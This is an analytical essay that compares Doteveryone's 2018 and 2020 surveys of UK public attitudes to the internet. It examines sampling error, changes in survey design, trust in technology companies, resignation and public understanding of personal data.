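# Doteveryone's 2020 Digital Attitudes Report and the Change in UK Public Opinion since 2018

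## The two surveys and how far they can be compared

In May 2020 the British think tank Doteveryone published *People, Power and Technology* (Miller, Kitcher and colleagues, 2020), the report of its second national survey of what people in the UK think of digital technology. In the survey, 81% of respondents thought the internet had made life better for people like them, while 58% thought it had had a positive effect on society. The share who thought it had made life "a lot" better for people like them was 38%, down from 50% in Doteveryone's first survey.

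The more alike the two surveys were, the more reliably a drop like that shows a change in opinion. The same firm ran both, and some questions match, but the samples differ and Doteveryone changed or dropped much of the first questionnaire.

### Doteveryone and its reasons for a second survey

Martha Lane Fox, who co-founded the travel site Lastminute.com and sits in the House of Lords, proposed Doteveryone on 30 March 2015 in the BBC's Richard Dimbleby Lecture. In *Dot Everyone*, Lane Fox (2015) argued that big commercial platforms were shaping much of people's digital lives and that the civic side needed more weight. She wanted a new national institution to educate everyone about the internet, put women at the heart of the technology sector and work on the ethical questions the internet raises. The result was a small charity that did research, built prototypes and lobbied for what it called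 responsible technology. It announced its closure 17 days after the 2020 report came out.

Doteveryone began fieldwork for its first survey in December 2017 and published the results in two reports with the same main title. Doteveryone's *People, Power and Technology* (2018), published in February, covered attitudes. *People, Power and Technology* by Miller, Coldicutt and Kitcher (2018), published in April, covered "digital understanding", Doteveryone's term for knowing the implications of using technology, as distinct from having the skills to use it. The survey is called the 2018 survey here, after its year of publication.

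That fieldwork came just before several events that changed the public debate about technology. In March 2018 the press revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had exploited the data of millions of Facebook users. In May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, a European law that gave people new rights over their personal data and led websites to show them many more consent notices. The British government then drew up plans to regulate online harms, such as abuse and material dangerous to children. Doteveryone posted its plan for the second survey, *Introducing People, Power and Technology*, in February 2020. The plan gave the scandal, GDPR and protests by technology workers as reasons to survey the public again, and pointed to the coming online harms law.

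The 2018 figures therefore reflect opinion before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, even those in the April report, which appeared after the story had broken. But one survey before and one after are not enough to separate the effects of the scandal, GDPR and two more years of living with smartphones.

### Two designs

BritainThinks, a research consultancy, carried out both surveys and both sets of focus groups, and two of its researchers worked on each.

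| | 2018 survey | 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | Online, 4–6 December 2017; telephone, 8–20 December 2017 | Online, 25 February–1 March 2020 |
| Sample | 2,038 internet users online, plus 500 people by telephone who went online once a week at most | More than 2,000 UK adults aged 18 and over, all online |
| Weighting | Gender, age, region | Gender, age, region, socio-economic group |
| Focus groups | 32 people from Watford and Leeds, July 2017, online and face to face | 30 people from England and Scotland, 24–25 March 2020, in eight video groups |
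| Funders | BBC for the attitudes research; BT, Sage and Omidyar Network as general supporters | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport; Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation; Scottish Government; Innovate UK; BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT; PwC UK; Bulb |

The 2017 focus groups met five months before the survey, early enough to help shape its questions. The 2020 groups met more than three weeks after the survey closed, so they could only help interpret the answers. In either case, thirty people cannot show how common an opinion is.

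The mix of funders also changed. Four of the seven funders in 2020 were public bodies, including the department then working on the online harms plans. Doteveryone stated that funders do not influence its priorities or policy positions. But all seven had a member of staff on the project's advisory board, and according to the February plan, Doteveryone had convened that board by the time it settled on the survey's themes. A department preparing to regulate has some interest in evidence that the public wants regulation. Nothing in the published wording suggests that anyone slanted the questions to produce such evidence, and there is very little reason to suspect this of a question carried over unchanged from 2017. Readers may want to check the wording of the new questions more carefully, since several of them are about regulation.

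### Sampling error and like-for-like comparison

A survey figure may differ from the true one simply because the pollster questioned some people and not everybody. This is sampling error. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a proportion *p* give a certain answer, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 2,000 people and an answer near 50%, the margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points either way. For a change between two such surveys it is about 3.1 points, because both surveys have sampling error. A shift of two points between 2018 and 2020 may therefore be due to chance, but a shift of twelve is far too large for chance to explain. For a group that makes up a quarter of each sample, the margin doubles, so a change of less than about six points is weak evidence of a real shift in opinion.

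These margins are best read as minimums. The formula assumes random selection, but online surveys commonly use panels of volunteers, and Doteveryone doesn't explain in either method note how BritainThinks found its online respondents. Weighting, which counts some people's answers more than others' so that the sample matches the population, usually widens the margin slightly more.

A larger sample reduces sampling error, but it can't correct for a change in the question. A like-for-like comparison requires asking similar samples the same question with the same answer options. If any of these differs, part of the apparent change in opinion may come from differences between the surveys.

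### The missing telephone sample

The most visible difference between the samples is the 500 telephone interviews, which Doteveryone did not repeat. These were meant to reach people who used the internet little or not at all. An online survey inherently misses such people. The Reuters Institute (2018) noted of its own online survey of news habits that those it misses tend to be older and less affluent, with limited formal education. Weighting by age does not correct for their absence, because it gives more weight to the older people in the sample, who are all online.

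If the later of two surveys covers only internet users, opinion can appear to change when it hasn't. Roughly one UK adult in ten had not used the internet in the three months before early 2017. Suppose that 54% of regular users gave a favourable answer about the internet and only 14% of everyone else did. With nine regular users for every other adult, the combined figure would be 50%. If a survey two years later covered only internet users, and nobody had changed their mind, the figure would be 54%. The four-point rise would come entirely from leaving out the less favourable group.

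It seems safe to assume that people who avoid the internet think less well of it. If so, the change in survey design should have raised the share of favourable answers in 2020, so it cannot explain the fall in enthusiasm. If the 50% from 2018 includes the telephone respondents, the fall among internet users was probably somewhat larger than the published figures suggest. Results that look steady are less reliable, because the change of sample could have masked a small real decline.

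Doteveryone did not mark which of its published 2018 percentages combine the online and telephone samples. It said that it asked the telephone respondents only "overarching" questions about attitudes, and that where it combined the two samples, it weighted the result to match the official share of adults who were not regular users. The detailed questions on data and business models went only to the online sample, so this uncertainty should not affect them. It may affect the general questions on whether the internet has been good for people and for society. Doteveryone released the data for both surveys under an open licence, which could be used to check which figures are combined.

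The other change, adding socio-economic group to the weighting, works in the opposite direction. In 2018, 57% of wealthier respondents thought the internet had made life a lot better for them, against 43% of the poorest. BritainThinks had not corrected that year's online sample for social class, so it might well have contained too many wealthier people. If it had ten percentage points too many of them and ten too few poor people, the overall figure would be 1.4 points too high (a tenth of the 14-point gap). That could account for little more than a point of the later fall.

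### Which questions carried over

The April 2018 report identified five "blindspots", aspects of technology that the public understood especially poorly: how adverts target people, how companies collect personal information, how online prices can vary between customers, where the news in people's feeds comes from, and how free services make money. The widest blindspot concerned information that other people share, as 83% did not know that companies could collect information about them in this way.

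In its February 2020 plan, Doteveryone promised to revisit the main blindspots, naming adverts, prices and news, to see whether they had changed. It also promised to cover fewer topics in more depth, and this second aim seems to have taken priority. When the report appeared in May, Miller and colleagues wrote that they had "not directly compared questions and blindspots from 2018" because new products, such as smart speakers and wearable devices, had spread so quickly.

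That is a fair reason for adding questions, but a weaker one for not repeating the old ones. Asking whether people know that two customers can see different prices for the same flight was as useful in 2020 as in 2017. The written findings of 2020 do not cover prices, and they cover news mainly through a question on whether people look for other sources, which measures behaviour more than understanding.

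The 2020 Digital Attitudes Report does not strictly follow its own disclaimer either, and compares a number of its results with those from 2018. Some of these comparisons are sound, and the published wording gives a rough guide to which topics can be compared.

The best evidence of change comes from questions that Doteveryone repeated. Two of these ask whether the internet has made life better or worse for "people like you", and whether it has had a positive or negative impact on society over the past five years. Doteveryone's closing report, *Five years fighting for better tech for everyone* (2020), prints nearly the same wording beside its account of the 2018 research. The repeated questions also include statements about terms and conditions, such as that there is no point in reading them because companies will do what they want anyway. Miller and colleagues gave figures from both years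 on whether companies make money by selling data, and these answers belong in the group too, though less certainly.

A second set of topics appears in both surveys in different words. The main case is how organisations collect and use personal data. Searches and purchases were separate items in 2018, but a single figure covered both in 2020. On responsibility, respondents in 2018 chose who should enforce rules on the fair treatment of customers, staff and society, while in 2020 they chose who should take the most responsibility for technology's impact. On the information that people look for before using a service, the 2018 report gave the share who could not find it out, whereas the 2020 question covered what people were "currently finding out", so someone who has never looked counts differently under the two. Comparisons of this kind can suggest the direction of a change, particularly where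 the gap is very large, but they are a poor guide to its size.

The remaining topics have published figures only for 2020. They include optimism about the future, the view that the technology sector is under-regulated, the belief that companies design services with users' best interests in mind, the feeling of having no say in what those companies do, concern about particular harms, and experience of reporting problems. Both surveys asked people about trade-offs, but the scenarios differed. The 2018 scenarios concerned closing bank branches and insecure delivery work, while the 2020 scenarios weighed regulation against choice and open expression. These 2020 figures describe one week early in the year and do not show change since 2018.

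### A survey from before the lockdown

Some of the coverage gave the wrong impression of when the survey took place. A day after the report was published, the Society for Computers and Law, a British association for technology lawyers, described the research as carried out "in the early stages of the covid-19 pandemic" (*Doteveryone report recommends creation of an Office for Responsible Technology*, 2020). This is true of the focus groups, which met on the first two days after the government imposed lockdown on 23 March, but it is misleading about the survey, which closed on 1 March, when offices and schools were still open. Computer Weekly's *British public largely distrustful of technology companies, says report* repeats the fall from 50% to 38% without giving the fieldwork dates or mentioning the different samples.

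Doteveryone stated the dates of the two stages, and Miller and colleagues cautioned that the timing had probably affected the responses. But the report opens with offices moving to Zoom and classrooms to Google, and it mixes quotations from people newly confined to their homes with percentages collected before lockdown. The participant who lives alone and calls technology a lifeline was speaking during lockdown, but the 81% and 38% figures come from before it, so they cannot show how lockdown affected anyone's opinion of the internet.

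## The internet's effect on people and on society

Doteveryone repeated two general questions, asking people whether, on balance, the internet had "made life better or worse for people like you", and whether over the past five years it had had "a positive or a negative impact on society overall". People could give a strong or a mild answer to either.

| Answer | 2018 survey | 2020 survey | Change in points | 95% margin on the change |
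|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life a lot better for people like me | 50% | 38% | −12 | ±3.1 |
| Life a little better | 32% | about 43% | +11 | ±3.0 |
| Life better, total | 82% | 81% | −1 | ±2.4 |
| Positive for society, total | 56% | 58% | +2 | ±3.1 |

The 43% figure is 81 minus 38, so rounding could make it off by one point. Doteveryone split its 2018 total for society into 12% who saw a very positive impact and 44% who saw a fairly positive one, while 20% saw a negative impact. For 2020, Miller and colleagues reported the 58% total, with slightly more "very positive" answers and slightly fewer negative ones.

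The margins come from the formula for a difference between two separate samples:

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂).

For the fall from 50% to 38%, with 2,000 people in each survey, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.000125 + 0.000118), or about 3.1 points, so the real fall was probably between 9 and 15 points. The same calculation for society gives a range from a one-point fall to a five-point rise, which is not evidence of a change.

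These margins assume simple random samples, and weighting can widen them. Smith and Olmstead (2018), in *Declining Majority of Online Adults Say the Internet Has Been Good*, reported a margin of 2.4 points for 2,002 people in an American telephone survey for the Pew Research Center. The formula for a simple random sample gives 2.2. If weighting widened Doteveryone's margin in the same proportion, it would rise from 3.1 points to 3.4. Even if the true margin were double the simple one, a 12-point fall would be well outside it.

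About as many people as before thought the internet had improved life for people like them, but far fewer thought it had improved life a lot. The surveys questioned different people, so they don't show how individuals' views changed. About one in nine people may have moved from "a lot" to "a little", or some may have moved from "a little" to "no difference" while others moved down from "a lot" to replace them.

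The answers also do not show why enthusiasm fell. People may have become disenchanted, or they may have grown used to the technology. The question sets no starting date, and somebody who has had a smartphone for ten years may no longer notice what it does for them. Miller and colleagues concluded that the scandals and political promises of those two years had had "little tangible impact" on people's attitudes to technology. That conclusion fits the two totals but is hard to reconcile with the 12-point fall, which they called significant.

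### The gap between personal and societal benefit

In 2018, 82% of respondents said the internet was good for people like them, while 56% said it was good for society, a gap of 26 percentage points. When Doteveryone announced the second survey in February 2020, it described the 2018 result as a "gulf" between the benefits people saw for themselves and the effects they saw on society. In the 2020 survey, the figures were 81% and 58%, a gap of 23 points.

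A three-point narrowing is too small to rely on. The same people answered both questions, so the margin of error on the change in the gap depends on how much their answers overlapped. If everyone who approved of the internet's effect on society also thought it had improved life for people like them, the margin would be about 2.7 points. If the two answers were unrelated, it would be about 3.9. Rounding could also account for up to three points, because both 2018 totals are sums of figures that Doteveryone had already rounded.

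The size of the gap depends partly on the wording of the questions, since one is about "better or worse" with no time limit and the other is about "positive or negative" over five years. The wording matters less for the change between surveys because it stayed nearly the same, but the five-year period shifted. Respondents in December 2017 were judging the period since late 2012, and those in early 2020 were judging the period since early 2015. The later verdict was no harsher, even though that period included the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

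Other answers from the first survey suggest why people hold both opinions at once. Doteveryone asked about the internet's good and bad effects in matching pairs. While 78% thought the internet helped people keep in touch, 66% thought it made them less likely to talk face to face. Similarly, 74% thought it helped people get products and services, and 69% thought it made it easier for criminals to scam them. On children, more people agreed with the bad effect than the good one, with 66% saying the internet made it harder to get them to play outside and 61% saying it helped them learn. Many of these benefits go to the person using the service, while many of the harms affect somebody else or the neighbourhood.

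The first survey also asked about specific trade-offs. If free one-day delivery for poorer families meant that local shops closed, 69% of respondents found it unacceptable and 19% found it acceptable. 56% found it unacceptable for a council to move all its services online and cut council tax if some residents then struggled to use the services. Doteveryone reported that poorer people objected especially strongly to such trade-offs.

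### If the 2018 figures include people who were offline

These calculations take the published 2018 figures at face value, though those may include the 500 telephone respondents, who rarely or never went online.

Smith and Olmstead's results give a rough idea of what people who are not online think. In their survey, 70% of American internet users called the internet mostly good for society, compared with 65% of all adults. Since 11% of adults were not online, roughly a quarter of that group must have called it mostly good.

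Suppose that a tenth of British adults were offline in 2017, and that 10% of them thought the internet had improved life a lot for people like them. If the published figure of 50% includes these adults, the figure for regular users must have been (50 − 0.1 × 10)/0.9, or about 54%. The fall to 38% would then be 16 points instead of 12.

The other two results would change more in meaning. Among regular users, the 82% who thought the internet had made life better would become 88%, making the fall to 81% seven points, well beyond sampling error. The 56% who were positive about its effect on society would become 59%, turning the small rise into an equally small fall.

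The percentages for offline people are invented, but the direction does not depend much on them. The fall in "a lot better" would be smaller than 12 points only if more than half of the people who hardly used the internet had said that it had made life a lot better for people like them. The extra weighting by socio-economic group in 2020 might then reduce the fall by a point. Enthusiasm weakened even with these adjustments. The finding that as many people as before felt some benefit is less secure, because it holds only if the 82% describes internet users alone or if offline people were nearly as positive as everyone else.

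### Whether the gap between rich and poor widened

In 2020, 85% of people on higher incomes thought the internet had made life better for them, compared with 75% of less well-off people. When asked about society, 62% and 52% said the same. Miller and colleagues wrote that the gap in perceived benefits between rich and poor, and between the digitally confident and everyone else, "has widened since 2018", and warned of a new group of people whom technology leaves behind.

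The published figures don't show whether the gap between wealthier and poorer people changed between 2018 and 2020. For 2018, Doteveryone published only the shares who said the internet had made life *a lot* better, which were 57% of wealthier people and 43% of the poorest, a gap of 14 points. The 2020 gap was 10 points, but it is based on the shares who reported any improvement, large or small, so the smaller figure doesn't mean the gap narrowed.

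The published 2018 figures are consistent with a ten-point gap between the wealthier group and the poorest, the same as in 2020. For example, if 30% of the wealthier group and 34% of the poorest had said "a little better", adding these to the published 57% and 43% would give 87% and 77%. If the two groups were the same size, their figures would also average out to the published 50% and 32% for everyone. Other equally plausible numbers would give a wider or narrower gap.

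There is even less published evidence for the claim about the digitally confident. The 2020 report counts people as frequent users if they knew of at least three of these five things and used them "a lot": smart home devices, smart speakers, biometric recognition, wearable devices and online financial firms with no high-street presence. Of these frequent users, 87% thought the internet had made life better for them, against 78% of light users. But the first report has no matching group, and Miller and colleagues described voice assistants and wearable devices as "relatively exotic" in 2018. The definition also picks out people who own gadgets, many of which cost money, and has little to do with time spent online. The gap between frequent and light users may therefore partly reflect the same income gap.

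The claim may still be true. The data tables that Doteveryone put on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, could settle it if they break down the same answer by the same income groups in both years. The change would need to be fairly large, because the margin of error on a change in the gap for "any improvement" is about seven points with 500 people in each income group and about five with 1,000. If the 2018 figures include the telephone respondents, that year's gap probably looks larger than it was among internet users, because people who are offline tend to be poorer, so a still wider gap in 2020 would be fairly convincing evidence for the claim.

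Catherine Miller, the report's first author, who led Doteveryone at the time, was more cautious at an online panel on the findings. Computer Weekly reported that Miller noted digital technology had grown alongside inequality and called for more research on "to what extent digital technologies really do exacerbate economic inequalities". Miller gave the example of the pandemic, when people in low-paid jobs had to go out to work and face a greater risk, while those in the knowledge economy could work from home.

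That is a good argument about who benefits from technology, but it concerns people's circumstances more than their opinions. A warehouse worker may gain less from the internet than an accountant and still say it has made life a lot better.

### Optimism about the future

Only 53% of respondents in 2020 were optimistic about how technology would affect their own lives, and 50% about its effect on society. There are no published 2018 figures to compare these with.

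| Optimistic about technology's effect on their own lives | | |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men 58% | Women 48% |
| Age | Under 45: 59% | Over 45: 48% |
| Income | Wealthier 57% | Less well off 48% |
| Use of newer technology | Frequent users 75% | Less frequent users 45% |

The pattern for society was similar. Optimism stood at 56% among men, which implies about 44% among women, and at 74% among frequent users.

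People over 65 were the age group most likely to say that the internet had been good for them and for society, but over-45s as a whole were less optimistic than younger people about what would come next. People can be glad of video calls and online shopping and still want no more disruption. One focus group participant praised the convenience of ordering things without leaving the house, then worried that machines would end up doing everything and leave people without a purpose.

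Miller and colleagues compared the 53% with the 81% who said life had got better, and took the difference as a sign that many people do not value innovation for its own sake. The comparison is loose, because the question about the past was about the internet, whereas the one about the future was about technology in general, which by 2020 might well have brought robots or facial recognition to mind. People who are not optimistic are also not necessarily pessimistic, and many may not know. The more notable result is that the gap between personal and societal views, which is wide for the past, shrinks to three points for the future. People seem much surer that the internet has helped them than that technology will keep helping them.

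### Earlier American and later British surveys

Pew asked American internet users a similar pair of questions in January 2014 and January 2018. Smith and Olmstead reported that the share calling the internet mostly a good thing for society fell from 76% to 70%, while the share calling it mostly good for them personally went from 90% to 88%. The gap between the two therefore grew from 14 points to 18. The share calling it mostly bad for society hardly changed. The people who stopped calling it good mostly said instead that it was some of both, an answer interviewers accepted but did not offer.

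In Pew's American surveys, opinion of the internet's effect on society weakened while opinion of its personal benefit held steady, whereas Doteveryone found the reverse. Differences in wording and timing could explain the contrast. Pew offered only "good" or "bad", so someone whose view fell from very good to slightly good would have answered "good" both times. If Doteveryone had asked its personal question that way, it would have found almost no change, from 82% to 81%. The decline Pew recorded came before Cambridge Analytica made headlines. If British opinion of the internet's social effects also fell between 2014 and 2017, Doteveryone started too late to record it.

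Older Americans changed their minds the most. Among internet users aged 65 and over, the share who thought the internet good for society dropped from 78% to 64%, compared with 79% to 74% among those under 30. In Britain in 2020, the over-65s were the most positive age group. Recruitment methods may partly explain the contrast. Pew telephoned people at random, and older people who fill in surveys online are probably keener on the internet than most people their age. The exclusion of people who are offline can't explain it, because both results leave them out.

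The closest figures for Britain since 2020 come from Ofcom, the communications regulator. According to its *Online Nation Report 2025* (2025), 33% of adult internet users thought the internet was good for society in June 2025, down from 40% a year earlier. The 33% can't be compared directly with Doteveryone's 58%, because Ofcom asks people to place themselves between "good for society" and "damaging to society", and nearly half choose the neutral middle. Some of them would probably have picked "fairly positive" in Doteveryone's survey.

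The fall within Ofcom's own series is better evidence. Each round surveyed more than 7,000 people, which gives a simple margin of error of about 1.6 points on a change, so chance is unlikely to explain a seven-point drop. But the make-up of the sample changed, with 3,083 people over 55 in 2025, up from 2,226 the year before, and the result depends on how well the weighting corrected for this.

In the same survey, the share who felt that the benefits of being online outweighed the risks for them personally fell from 71% in June 2023 to 67% a year later and 65% in June 2025. Most of those who left this group became neutral, and only 7% thought the risks were greater. People in professional and office-based households were more positive than those in manual or unemployed ones (68% against 60%), a gap close to the ten points Doteveryone found between income groups. People from minority ethnic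 groups were less likely than white people to feel that they personally benefited overall (60% against 68%), but more likely to think the internet was good for society (37% against 33%).

These figures come from a survey that Ofcom runs twice a year through an online panel. Ofcom keeps its page *Experiences of using online services* (2024) up to date and added data tables for a further round in April 2026, so the June 2025 figures are no longer the latest.

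Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), published the same month, used a separate survey on media use. It put the share of online adults who think the benefits of being online outweigh the risks at 59%, down from 72% a year before. Ofcom surveyed people aged 16 and over in autumn 2025, partly online and partly face to face. It also changed the method that year, and its notes describe the trends as only indicative. Much of the 13-point drop may well come from the new method, since the twice-yearly survey recorded a fall of two points on a similar question between June 2024 and June 2025.

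## Trust in companies, understanding of data and the sense of powerlessness

In the 2020 survey, 19% of respondents believed technology companies design their products and services with people's best interests in mind. Miller and colleagues interpreted this as high distrust, but published no earlier figure for the same statement. The closest result from 2018 is that 25% trusted technology companies to do the right thing and so saw no need to understand terms and conditions.

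The fall from 25% to 19% is well outside sampling error, but the question changed between the two surveys. In 2020 respondents judged companies' motives, and somebody can think a bank is out for profit and still trust it to behave properly. The 2018 statement combined two claims, that companies will do the right thing and that this makes it unnecessary to understand the terms. A person who trusted companies but liked to know what they were signing had good reason to disagree with it. If people had seen the 2020 statement in 2017, the result could have been above 25% or below 19%.

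Doteveryone knew how much wording can change survey answers. Its blog post *The public shaping the impacts of tech* (2018), published the month after the second 2018 report, cited a YouGov poll in which 55% of Britons supported making phone manufacturers unlock password-protected phones. Support rose to 64% when the stated purpose was tackling crime and to 68% when it was combating terrorism.

The other 81% did not necessarily distrust companies, because some may have neither agreed nor disagreed. About a third did neither on another statement in the 2020 survey, with which 41% agreed and 24% disagreed. In a later survey that asked about distrust more directly, 51% said they did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, according to Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*.

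### Trust in other surveys and in the focus groups

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, repeated a question on trust over roughly the same period. It asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, their trust and confidence in companies and organisations storing and using their personal information. The ICO's *Information Rights Strategic Plan* (2019) compares the first two rounds shown below, and Research Live's *UK public split over trust in organisations’ use of data* (2020) gives the third.

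| ICO survey | High trust (4–5) | Middle (3) | Low trust (1–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| June 2019 | 32% | 30% | 38% |
| June–July 2020 | 27% | 45% | 28% |

Each round questioned more than 2,100 adults online, and with samples of that size, chance could explain the changes between 2018 and 2019. In 2020 the share of people with high trust fell, but the share with low trust fell twice as far, and the share giving the middle answer rose 15 points. A shift that large in one year may reflect lockdown or some change in how the survey worked. National Technology News' *ICO survey reveals falling public trust in data handling* mentions only the fall in trust in its headline.

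The question covers hospitals and banks as well as technology firms. For social messaging platforms, which are closer to Doteveryone's subject, the share of people with high trust was 15% in both 2018 and 2019. Trust in organisations generally rose from 21% in 2017 to 34% in 2018, according to the ICO's *Organisations must continue to improve transparency and accountability*. That period included both the Cambridge Analytica scandal and the start of GDPR, so the scandal did not obviously damage general trust.

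Some of Doteveryone's focus group participants remembered losing trust. One said that five years earlier they "would have actually scored them much higher on trust", and that they had trusted companies less and less since. Another thought social media companies' "snooping" had got worse over the same period. Unlike the percentages, these comments suggest reasons for a decline.

These recollections are weak evidence that trust declined between the two surveys. People often reconstruct their old opinions from what they know now, and the participant who remembered higher trust immediately began talking about Facebook in 2007. Five years before the focus groups was 2015, which means much of the loss could have come before Doteveryone's first survey in 2018. A third participant thought companies were trying harder to earn trust and had made it easier to opt out.

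Large surveys can also have the weakness of relying on people's own accounts of how they have changed. MLex's *Trust in organizations’ use of personal data declines, UK privacy regulator says* (2026) reported that the ICO questioned more than 7,800 adults for a report published in August 2026, and that more than a quarter said their trust in organisations using their data had declined over the past year.

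### Resignation

Many people have misgivings about the services they use but use them anyway because they believe they cannot change what companies do. Two statements about terms and conditions express this resignation, and Doteveryone published figures for them from both surveys.

| Statement | 2018 survey | 2020 survey | 95% margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have no choice but to sign up, even with concerns | 47% | 47% | ±3.1 points |
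| There is no point reading the terms, because companies will do what they want anyway | 43% | 45% | ±3.1 points |

Miller and colleagues correctly called these attitudes "largely unchanged", but Computer Weekly reported that the public was "increasingly resigned" to how technology firms operate. The wording of the report may have encouraged this, since it says elsewhere that people "have become resigned to bad experiences". The two repeated statements support neither claim about resignation.

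Resignation was already common before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In December 2017, 43% said it didn't matter whether they trusted organisations with their data, because they needed those organisations in daily life. A quarter saw no point in changing their privacy settings because they thought companies would get round them. And 58% signed up to services without reading the terms.

More surprisingly, the share who felt they had no choice stayed at 47%, even though GDPR's new rights came in between the two surveys. One focus group participant had noticed many more pop-ups asking for consent, but a consent notice may do little for someone whose employer or family has already chosen a particular app.

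Three other results from 2020 have no published equivalent from 2018:

- 67% said that people like them "don't have any say in what technology companies do".
- 50% thought it was part and parcel of being online that others would try to cheat or harm them.
- 32% wanted products that better reflected their values but said these were not available.

Miller and colleagues presented all three as evidence of resignation. The 67% may partly be realistic, because few customers have a say in what any large company does. Someone who expects scams may be more careful rather than resigned. The statements about terms and conditions are better evidence of resignation, especially the one about signing up despite concerns.

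### Whether people understood more about their data

On the face of it, people learned a great deal about data between the two surveys.

| What people believed | 2018 survey | 2020 survey | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations use personal information to target adverts | 70% | 79% | Different question structure |
| They use it to personalise information | 66% | 75% | Different question structure |
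| They sell it to other organisations | 56% | 72% | Different question structure |
| They collect information that other people share about you | 17% | 57% | Different list of answers |
| Search engines make money by selling data | 43% | 51% | Probably like-for-like |
| Social media companies do | 38% | 51% | Probably like-for-like |
| Free apps do | 30% | 40% | Probably like-for-like |

Miller and colleagues described the rise in awareness of how organisations use data as "a significant increase". In a footnote to that sentence in the PDF edition, they caution that the questions "cannot be directly compared" because their structure differed, and then give the 2018 figures. Doteveryone's web edition makes the same claim without the footnote. If the questions aren't comparable, these figures can't show how much of the increase is real.

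The footnote doesn't describe the change in structure, but such changes can affect the results a lot. Some people stop after a few items when they are asked to tick whatever applies in a long list. More people usually say yes to an item if they have to answer yes or no to each one.

The 2018 survey produced very different figures for awareness of targeted advertising, depending on the question. While 70% recognised that companies use personal information to target adverts, only 55% knew that what they entered on websites and social media could help do this. About 80% had noticed adverts based on things they had viewed or searched for. These figures, all collected in the same week, span about 25 points, much more than the apparent nine-point rise to 79%.

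Merging searches and purchases into one item also makes the two years hard to compare. In 2018, 68% knew that organisations collected data about searches and 70% knew the same about purchases, while 85% chose the combined item in 2020. The share who knew about at least one of the two in 2018 could have been anything from 70%, if everyone who knew about searches also knew about purchases, to nearly 100%, so 85% might have chosen the combined item then as well.

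The rise from 17% to 57% for information that other people share is harder to attribute to the new question. Even if that question accounted for 25 points, the whole spread in the 2018 figures on adverts, awareness would still have risen by 15. So the increase is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The Cambridge Analytica scandal is a plausible cause, because the firm obtained data on many people through their Facebook friends.

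The results on business models are firmer, since the rises of 8 to 13 points are all well beyond the margin of error of about three points. Awareness of advertising as a source of income hardly changed, at a little over 60% for both search engines and social media. In 2018, 24% said they did not know how online services made money, compared with 14% to 20% in 2020, depending on the service.

### Knowledge or suspicion

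It is debatable whether believing that companies sell data counts as understanding. Google and Facebook make most of their money by charging advertisers to reach chosen audiences, and both deny selling personal data. Someone who ticks "sells data" may roughly understand this business, or may simply suspect the worst. The belief is linked to mistrust. In the ICO's 2019 survey, 27% of people with low trust said their trust was low because organisations share or sell personal information.

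The first survey included some practices that Doteveryone believed companies did not engage in, which helps to separate what people knew from what they suspected. Only 7% believed that companies collected phone conversations held near a device, and 5% that they collected eye movements. The written findings for 2020 don't mention a similar check, though one focus group participant wondered whether a smart speaker had picked up a word like "dog food" and passed it on to advertisers.

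Miller and colleagues also acknowledged that understanding remained shallow. Three-quarters of people said that organisations use data to personalise information, but 41% agreed that they would see the same results as everyone else on most search engines, and only 24% disagreed. The first two figures add up to 116%, so at least 16% of people must have held both beliefs. These beliefs don't strictly contradict each other, as a person may have been thinking of personalised shopping recommendations or a news feed. Still, many people seem to have known that organisations personalise information without applying this to search engines, which they probably used every day.

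The report also claims that people were growing more confident in their understanding, and supports this with focus group quotations. The ICO figures don't show this growth. The share who felt they had a good understanding of how organisations use their data was 18% in 2018 and 16% in 2019, a difference that chance could explain. Knowledge may still have grown, because people who learn more may also realise how much they had missed. Both survey rounds also came after GDPR took effect, so they would not capture any earlier rise caused by the publicity around it.

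### Why understanding did not bring control

Doteveryone's explanation came from its earlier work on public campaigns. In *Engaging the Public with Responsible Technology*, Miller (2019) used the COM-B model from behavioural science, in which people need capability, opportunity and motivation to change their behaviour. Capability includes understanding, confidence and enough mental energy. Opportunity means that people's surroundings, in this case the design of the service, allow them to act. Motivation means that acting seems worth the trouble. In this model, better understanding improves only capability.

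Miller drew on a ten-day online group of 24 people and a follow-up workshop. When participants tried to change the settings on their devices, many found the menus overwhelming. One was reluctant to change anything because nothing explained what the change would do. Another had changed some privacy settings but was unsure whether they had made any difference, and that uncertainty weakens the motivation to do it again. Miller argued that giving people responsibility without the opportunity to act would leave them "disengaged and cynical".

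The 2020 survey offers some support for this on the information people look for before using an online service.

| Information | Important to know | Important, and currently find it out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the service is reliable | 95% | 54% |
| How the company keeps personal data secure | 94% | 25% |
| Whether I can control how much data I share | 89% | 25% |
| Whether it will work on my device | 87% | 63% |
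| Whether other customers are satisfied | 85% | 63% |
| The company's ethics or values | 82% | 16% |
| Its effect on the climate and environment | 70% | 11% |

Miller and colleagues took the low figures to show what people *can* find out, and at the launch panel Catherine Miller said that only 25% "can actually get any of that information". But the question asked what people were finding out, so people who never look also lower the figures. Saying that security matters takes no effort, so the 94% figure probably overstates how many people would spend time on it.

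Even so, availability seems to matter. People were much more likely to find out about customer satisfaction than about data security, though fewer called customer satisfaction important. App stores display customer ratings prominently. When the ICO asked more directly whether it was easy to find out how organisations store and use people's personal information, only 23% agreed and 64% disagreed, in both 2018 and 2019.

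The survey also asked how often people had taken protective steps over the past year.

| Step | Ever | Most or all of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Checked privacy settings | 73% | 31% |
| Looked for other sources of news or content | 67% | 27% |
| Used an ad blocker | 56% | 30% |
| Used private browsing | 47% | 13% |
| Gave false information on a form | 43% | 10% |
| Used a privacy-focused service such as DuckDuckGo | 19% | 7% |

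(The text of the report gives 46% for false information, against 43% in its table.)

Miller and colleagues concluded that people tend to do these things only occasionally. This describes private browsing fairly well but is less useful for privacy settings, which a person may need to check only once or twice a year. Even among careful people, few would say they check their settings "most of the time".

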